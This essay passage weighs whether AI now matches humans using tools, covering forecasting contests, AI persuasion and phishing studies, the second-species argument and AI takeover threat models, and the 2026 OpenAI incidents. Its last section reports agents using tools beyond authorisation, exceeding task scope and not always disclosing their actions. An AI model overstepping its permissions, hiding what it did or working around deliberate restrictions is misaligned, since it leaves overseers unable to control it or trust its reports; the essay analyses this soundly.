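This result doesn't meet the wording of the prediction. The institute itself says the evidence fits parity better than outperformance. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and had to estimate statistically how they would compare with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays fixed. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in saying this, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters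 for autumn 2026.

Many ForecastBench questions also have little to do with geopolitics. A program generates them from data such as share prices and Wikipedia statistics, and according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the questions with known answers are mostly short-term. The questions from prediction platforms are closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind, but they come with the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August no entrant had reliably beaten that price, while 442 had done worse. An AI could therefore get a very good score by copying a forecast that people helped to make.

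Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants answered questions on a wide range of subjects, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

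The cup shows that AI can beat very good individual forecasters, but it doesn't refute the prediction. The questions weren't all geopolitical, the people weren't working as a team, and the winner of any one contest is partly lucky. Updating forecasts often also helps in this kind of contest, and that is easier for a program than for someone with a day job.

The closest match to the prediction is a regular contest, also run by Metaculus, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reported that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

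The forecasting prediction has held so far, but narrowly, and AI's rapid improvement makes it less likely to keep holding. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) says he changed his mind within a year about whether AI was close to the best human forecasters, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The bots should level off at around the professionals' present score if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the limit, and pull ahead if the AI Futures Project is right.

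When a forecasting bot wins, it isn't entirely clear how much of the credit belongs to the AI alone. The startup Mantic gives its system paywalled data, and Preseen tries to work out which pundits are worth listening to. Developers can also rerun a bot on past questions, without letting it see later information, to find out which changes would have helped. Even if one counts such a bot as a group of people working with the help of AI, their main contribution is building the system, so its wins don't show that a person could improve its individual forecasts by adjusting them.

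Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the best approach is to combine superforecasters with AI. That may well be true while the forecasters and AI are about equally good, as it was in chess. But the contests above don't test this, because they don't compare a bot with the same bot plus a superforecaster.

### Persuading people to hurt themselves

The other prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The condition about self-interest is important. In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss an experiment in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They didn't think this showed that AI could get people to do something dangerous, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

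In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. That counts as meaningfully outperforming trained humans, but it doesn't meet the condition about self-interest, for the reason Kapoor and Narayanan had given more than a year earlier.

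A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing whether an AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. People took a quiz in which correct answers earned them money, while a persuader tried to influence their answers. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than human persuaders and cost the quiz-takers more money. The human persuaders were paid for success but weren't trained. The quiz-takers also didn't know they were acting against their interests.

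In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested fraudulent emails on 101 volunteers. Emails written by human experts and emails written automatically by AI each got 54% of recipients to click on a link. When a person helped the AI, the figure was 56%, too small an improvement to mean much in a study of this size. The AI matched experts at a task criminals carry out, but it did not beat them, and clicking on a link is a fairly small mistake.

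None of these studies meets every condition of the prediction. An experiment that did would require persuading people to do themselves serious harm, and no ethics committee should allow it. Evidence might eventually come from fraud cases, if investigators could compare how much money people lose to scams run by AI with how much they lose to scams run by experienced criminals.

The prediction therefore stands as written, but the argument behind it now looks weak. Kapoor and Narayanan thought trained humans were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, but professional canvassers plainly weren't. In the argument's defense, people may resist much harder when something is bad for them, which would reduce a better persuader's advantage, but it would be surprising if such a large advantage disappeared completely.

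### Setting goals and judging results

Defenders of human-AI teams can reply that these tests leave out choosing the question and judging how much the answer is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a growing share of human work to be specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten mathematical research problems and 24 hours each, with no human input. The best system solved nine. But people had chosen the problems, and thirty experts graded the solutions. They found major errors in every solution from one system, which used an openly available model. A mathematician given only that system's proofs would have needed someone to tell them the proofs were wrong.

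If people contribute as judges, experiments can measure how much. Suppose an AI writes four solutions and each has an independent 50% chance of being right. A perfect judge would pick a right answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), while picking at random would give 50%. If the AI picks a right answer 75% of the time and a person picks one 85% of the time, the person's judgement adds ten percentage points. If the person picks one only 65% of the time, the AI should choose.

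Oversight is harder to measure, because a reviewer who approves everything may be careless or may have a very good AI. Researchers can tell the difference by planting mistakes and counting how many the reviewer catches and how many good answers the reviewer rejects. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into the scans they check.

The *AutoAnalysis* project was itself a collaboration between people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues decided what to study and set the criteria for including papers. AI agents then searched 15,495 records, selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and another AI checked samples of its own. The study needed people, but a check of 30 papers can miss many errors. If the agents had made mistakes in 5% of papers, a sample of 30 would include none of those papers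 about a fifth of the time.

Researchers could measure the value of setting goals by having a client write instructions for an AI and having another AI write instructions from the same background information. The client would then rate the results without knowing whose instructions produced them. If the client's instructions produced better results, the difference would show what the client had added. That difference might well shrink as models got better at working out what people want.

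Part of this contribution can't be measured as skill, though. If someone wants a blue kitchen, an AI that paints it a more tasteful green hasn't done a better job. Researchers can measure how well an AI guesses the owner's preference, but they need the owner to tell them whether it guessed right.

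## Whether human dominance rests on skill with tools or on control of them

A homeowner can tell a painter who knows more about paint to make the kitchen blue, because the homeowner owns it. If people's power over AI works the same way, AI could match people with every tool and still have to follow their instructions. But people didn't come to dominate other animals by holding legal title to them. Some philosophers and AI researchers think people dominate animals because they are more capable, and that AI could come to dominate people the same way.

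### The second-species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out this worry as a short argument. AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of extinction or some other permanent disaster. People usually put the argument in terms of thinking ability, but coordination probably belongs in it too:

1. Humans dominate other animals. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
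2. This is mainly because people think and coordinate better than other animals do.
3. If another kind of agent came to think and coordinate better than people, it would dominate them too.
4. AI will become that kind of agent.
5. People will therefore lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.

AI Impacts quotes five people who have made versions of the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2015 why chimpanzees haven't flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that people can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine could do this even better. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in 2020 that humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, expected conflict between two species that both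 wanted to be dominant, and in 2017 thought a merger of people and machines was probably the best outcome. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, though he also calls the argument "very far from airtight logic".

Greater intelligence doesn't always bring dominance. Elephants are much cleverer than moths but don't rule over them, and calculators are better at sums than anyone alive, yet nobody worries that they will take control. A defender of the claim that intelligence brings dominance can reply that it does so only above some threshold, which elephants haven't reached. That may be true, but only humans have crossed the threshold, and they differ from other species in many ways at once, so it's hard to tell which difference made them dominant.

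Step 5 also claims much more than step 3. Powerful countries have dominated weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. Humans have treated other animals much worse, though, and a second species might treat people more like animals than like colonies.

### A genius in the Stone Age

Katja Grace, that page's main author, had already attacked step 2 two years earlier in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he has inherited what millions of people worked out and can coordinate with strangers through banks and instant messages, though he is no cleverer than Alice. By this argument, an AI with one person's intelligence and nothing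 else should be about as powerful as Alice.

An AI twice as clever as anyone else would get a bigger share of the technology that everybody can already buy, rather than technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So we shouldn't expect a machine slightly cleverer than a person to design better weapons than a whole society can.

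This is a strong objection to stories in which a single machine becomes slightly smarter than its makers and takes over within days. It's weaker against language models, which, as cultural technologies in Gopnik's sense, start with much of the shared knowledge that Bob inherited. If shared knowledge made people powerful, the models start from a very good position. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating, which would leave it at least as well placed to compete as the simpler argument implies.

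Holden Karnofsky makes a different reply in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks AIs would be a problem even if each had roughly human abilities, because they could come to outnumber people and have more resources, and could then coordinate against them. The numbers can get large because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to work at human level. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computers used for training could run

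10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

copies for a year. Both inputs are guesses, and if a copy needed a hundred times as much computation there would be only three million. That would still be many more people than worked on the Manhattan Project. But all these copies would begin their lives on somebody else's computers, doing whatever work the owner had bought the computers for.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that people will eventually build an AI capable of taking over, even if the first slightly superhuman AI could not. They expect people to keep building more capable systems because people want things that are very hard to get, such as an end to all disease, and because competitors keep raising the standard.

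This reply leaves out changes in the world that an AI would have to take over. A modern soldier with a machine gun could terrify an ancient army, but no soldier can conquer a modern country alone, because everyone else has better weapons too. Soldiers sometimes do it together, but most attempted coups need many people to break their promises at the same moment while trusting each other to keep new ones. So a lot depends on whether AIs would side with each other or help people keep other AIs in check.

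### An agent against a person with the same machine

Grace also objected that AI agents may not be much better than people equipped with non-agentic machines, meaning programs that do work on request without pursuing a goal of their own. An agent that made art would be far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. Her claim is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI isn't more intelligent than people acting with its help, but hers is more modest because she doesn't predict that people will stay ahead. She argues that if the gap is small, people will lose control more slowly and have more chances to prevent it, for example by subsidising human involvement.

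She gives three reasons why agents might still have an advantage. There may be no way to build an equally good tool that isn't an agent. An agent can keep the final goal in view at every step, while a tool handles only its own part. And people use their own minds more smoothly than they use a tool. Someone good at mental arithmetic will do it constantly in a supermarket, where hardly anyone would bother with a calculator. But getting out a calculator takes very little time compared with buying a house, so she expects this advantage to matter mostly for small, quick tasks.

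A reader commented on Grace's essay that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs must be better than a person and an AI. This follows only if the AI is better at the person's share of the job. In the experiments on human-AI teams, people helped where they were already better than the AI and mostly hindered the work where they weren't. The reader is therefore right about a growing number of tasks, but not all of them.

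The objection depends on a distinction between tools and agents that has also blurred. In 2022 people could choose between them, and nearly all the useful products were tools. Today a programmer who wants the best tool gets a coding agent and gives it a goal. The realistic comparison is now between an agent that answers to a person and one that doesn't, and the two may be equally good at the work.

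### What to expect if AI catches up

People have attributed human dominance to individual intelligence, shared culture, cooperation and ownership of resources. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about a world in which AI uses tools as well as people do.

Individual intelligence doesn't seem to be the main cause of human dominance. If it were, we'd expect the cleverest people to have most of the power among humans, and they don't. We'd also expect Franklin's sailors, who were presumably no stupider than the Inuit, to have done much better in the Arctic. On that view, skill with tools is mostly a symptom of intelligence, so an AI that matched people with tools would probably be near them in intelligence, and each further improvement would move power towards AI.

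On the cultural explanation, an AI gains a great deal from human writing, but so does everyone who uses it. The AI would gain an advantage over people only if it added to knowledge faster than they could and kept its additions private. Grace doubts that it would keep them private, because households sell their labour to the rest of society instead of building up their own technology, and she expects AI's work to be sold in the same way. AI might also lack the knowledge that people pick up from working alongside each other, much of it unwritten.

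Cooperation gives more cause for concern. Two copies of a model can exchange a long document in seconds, and they don't compete for credit. If humans became dominant because they could work together in large groups, groups of AIs might do so more effectively. But fast communication doesn't guarantee shared goals. Copies working for rival companies have conflicting instructions, and it isn't clear whether they would follow those instructions or cooperate with each other.

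Companies are a useful comparison because they pursue goals, can do things that no individual can, and have interests that differ from everyone else's. Grace points out that much of the usual case for AI catastrophe would apply to them too, yet people have mostly kept them under some sort of control. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a company consists of people who only partly agree with each other, and that it can't keep increasing its abilities as AI might. In other words, the rest of us may be safe from companies because the people in them cooperate rather badly.

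If power comes from owning resources, an AI gains very little power by matching human skill. An agent that does the work of a hundred accountants earns money for whoever owns or rents it. The accountants, however, lose most of their bargaining power, because the skill they were paid for is no longer scarce. On this view, humans could remain dominant as a group while most individuals became much less powerful.

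Ownership can't explain how humans first became dominant, though. A chimpanzee doesn't own its forest because people don't recognise its claim, and people can ignore the claim because they were already more powerful. Property explains fairly well how people divide power among themselves today, but it explains less well what would happen if something could ignore property altogether. I think culture and cooperation together best explain how humans got ahead, and ownership best explains why an equally skilled AI wouldn't immediately catch up.

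### Clever people don't run the world

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks people worry about the wrong kind of ability. He discusses defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals in many areas. Somebody pointed out that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Stalin perhaps the most intelligent who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the government he leads.

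Grace had collected similar evidence. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than other people.

This evidence is limited because all these people are human. Height predicts little about success among professional basketball players because they are all very tall. Few people with very low intelligence become president, and no chimpanzee has. The evidence shows that charisma, allies and legitimacy can outweigh the differences in intelligence found among humans, but not that they would outweigh a much larger difference.

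Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain gained an empire partly because it had so many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat their competitors in the ordinary ways, and thinks this is more likely than one AI outwitting everybody. A reader replied that thousands of cooperating copies could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. This is plausible, especially since AI has now beaten professional canvassers at persuasion. But a firm also needs customers, a bank account and a legal owner, and Patel doesn't say who that owner would be.

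Some critics go further and say that "superintelligence" is a misleading name for better equipment. AI researchers often point to hardware when they explain why machines could surpass people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, notes that neurons fire 100 to 200 times a second while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second, and that a brain uses about 20 watts while a data centre can use hundreds of megawatts. The critics argue that these advantages, along with more memory, instant copying and shared knowledge, only give machines better resources for the same kind of thinking.

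Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the word "superintelligent", but that matters less than they suggest. A person who could think a million times faster and make copies of themselves would be frightening even if others could in principle follow all their thoughts. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, modern people are "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors only because of their equipment. The more useful part of their criticism is that equipment has an owner, needs a power supply and can be taken away.

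### Knowing the dose and signing the prescription

Even if an agent were as good as a doctor at choosing the right drug and dose, it couldn't get a pill to a patient unless somebody gave it access to the hospital's ordering system. The hospital owns the pills and the computers, and the law lets only a licensed professional prescribe. The agent and the doctor can therefore be equally skilled but have very different amounts of power.

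An agent can also have access to a tool without the authority to use it. If the ordering system accepts the agent's request without checking for a doctor's approval, the patient gets the pills even if no doctor approved them. Authority is a rule about who may do something, and it affects what happens only when people or machines enforce it.

Skill can also help an agent get the other things. A good hacker can gain access without permission, a good trader can earn money, and a persuasive speaker can get people to hand over authority. Grace sees no good reason to assume that a lead in intelligence eventually beats a lead in everything else, but there is no good reason to rule it out either. How quickly skill turns into power probably depends on how good security is, who keeps the profits, and how suspicious people remain.

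People can also keep their legal authority but lose most of the power that comes with it. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, at nine months old, and a council governed in his name for years. Jenner and Treutlein describe a similar future in which people formally own the whole economy but become less and less able to get the results they want, perhaps without noticing. *Control Inversion*, an essay that Clark (2025) discusses in *Import AI 435*, likewise argues that AI systems will ultimately absorb power from people instead of granting it to them.

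Against this, people already rely on software that is far better at its job than they are, without losing control of it. Drivers can switch to another navigation program if theirs keeps giving bad directions, because they can tell when it has sent them the wrong way. But a government that relied on AI for economic policy might need years to find out whether the advice had been good, and might need another AI to explain the answer.

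### What AI still needs from people

Current AI couldn't survive a rebellion that killed everyone, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity, as AI Impacts points out. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, suggests forecasting when AI will stop depending on people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings to house the chips.

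Chips may be the hardest part. According to the blog post *The Silicon Leash*, every advanced chip depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML needs more than 5,000 suppliers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know which setting keeps a particular machine from going wrong.

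Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. A capable enough AI might also relearn it by trial and error. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

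Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are held back mainly by their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too, particularly their hands and the cost of repairs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't much use in a remote mine. Lee also expects companies to automate 99% of many jobs and hire a person for the rest, such as being on site at a mine in Chile or crawling under a floor to connect a cable, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything.

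Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and would like researchers to track how this number falls. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI would need only that many willing or coerced helpers. Lee thinks AI could manage a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

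However, needing people doesn't mean obeying them. Aristocracies needed peasants to grow their food, but this gave the peasants little power unless they could collectively refuse to work. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra accepts that AI systems might keep firm control of the world while still depending on humans for important physical work. Still, dependence gives an AI a reason to avoid open conflict. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on assuming that an AI could take over very easily, and that its choices become much more complicated if it can't.

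Some of these dependencies are weakening faster than others. AI already helps to design chips and write the software that runs on them, but people still do much of the manufacturing. The need for electricity is growing. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that greater intelligence has required more computing power, data and energy, so AI is moving into ever larger data centres. That makes it easier for a government to find where to shut AI down, but also leaves fewer people able to do so. Maintenance will probably depend on people for longer, because robots still cope badly with unfamiliar tools.

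Agents' dependence on human permission is weakening fastest, because somebody can change it by clicking a button. A company that wants an agent to work through the night has to let it act without asking. When human review becomes a bottleneck, as it has at Anthropic, it is tempting to do less of it. People can restore this dependency whenever they like if they accept slower work, which isn't true of a chip factory.

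### When agents went beyond their permissions

In 2026 OpenAI's agents used their tools in ways nobody had authorised, and the company told more than 100 organisations about such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had gone beyond the scope of its tasks and hadn't always disclosed what it had done, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

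NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the withheld model was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became hard. Persistence is a large part of skill with tools, since a model that stops at the first error message won't finish many tasks. But a model that looks for a way around every obstacle may also find a way around the ones that people put there on purpose. If so, the same training can improve skill and make control harder, unless developers also teach the model to distinguish faults from deliberate restrictions.

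The incidents show that a rule about what an agent may do is different from a barrier that stops it, and that current agents are skilled enough for the difference to matter outside the laboratory. They don't show that the agents wanted power, because an agent can exceed its authority just by trying to finish a job, as employees sometimes do.

People still had control that the agents couldn't match. OpenAI owned the computers, so it could stop the training and keep the model from customers, however good the model was with tools, as we'd expect if power depends on ownership as well as skill. But OpenAI also decided when to start again, resuming training of its most advanced models on 1 October and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. It may have fixed the problems in that time, but a company with competitors would have had a strong reason to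 hurry either way.

Stopping an agent also requires someone to notice what it's doing. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, which suggests it didn't detect all the incidents as they happened. Researchers could measure this part of control directly by recording how long an unauthorised action goes unnoticed, how much the agent does in the meantime, and how much of that people can undo.
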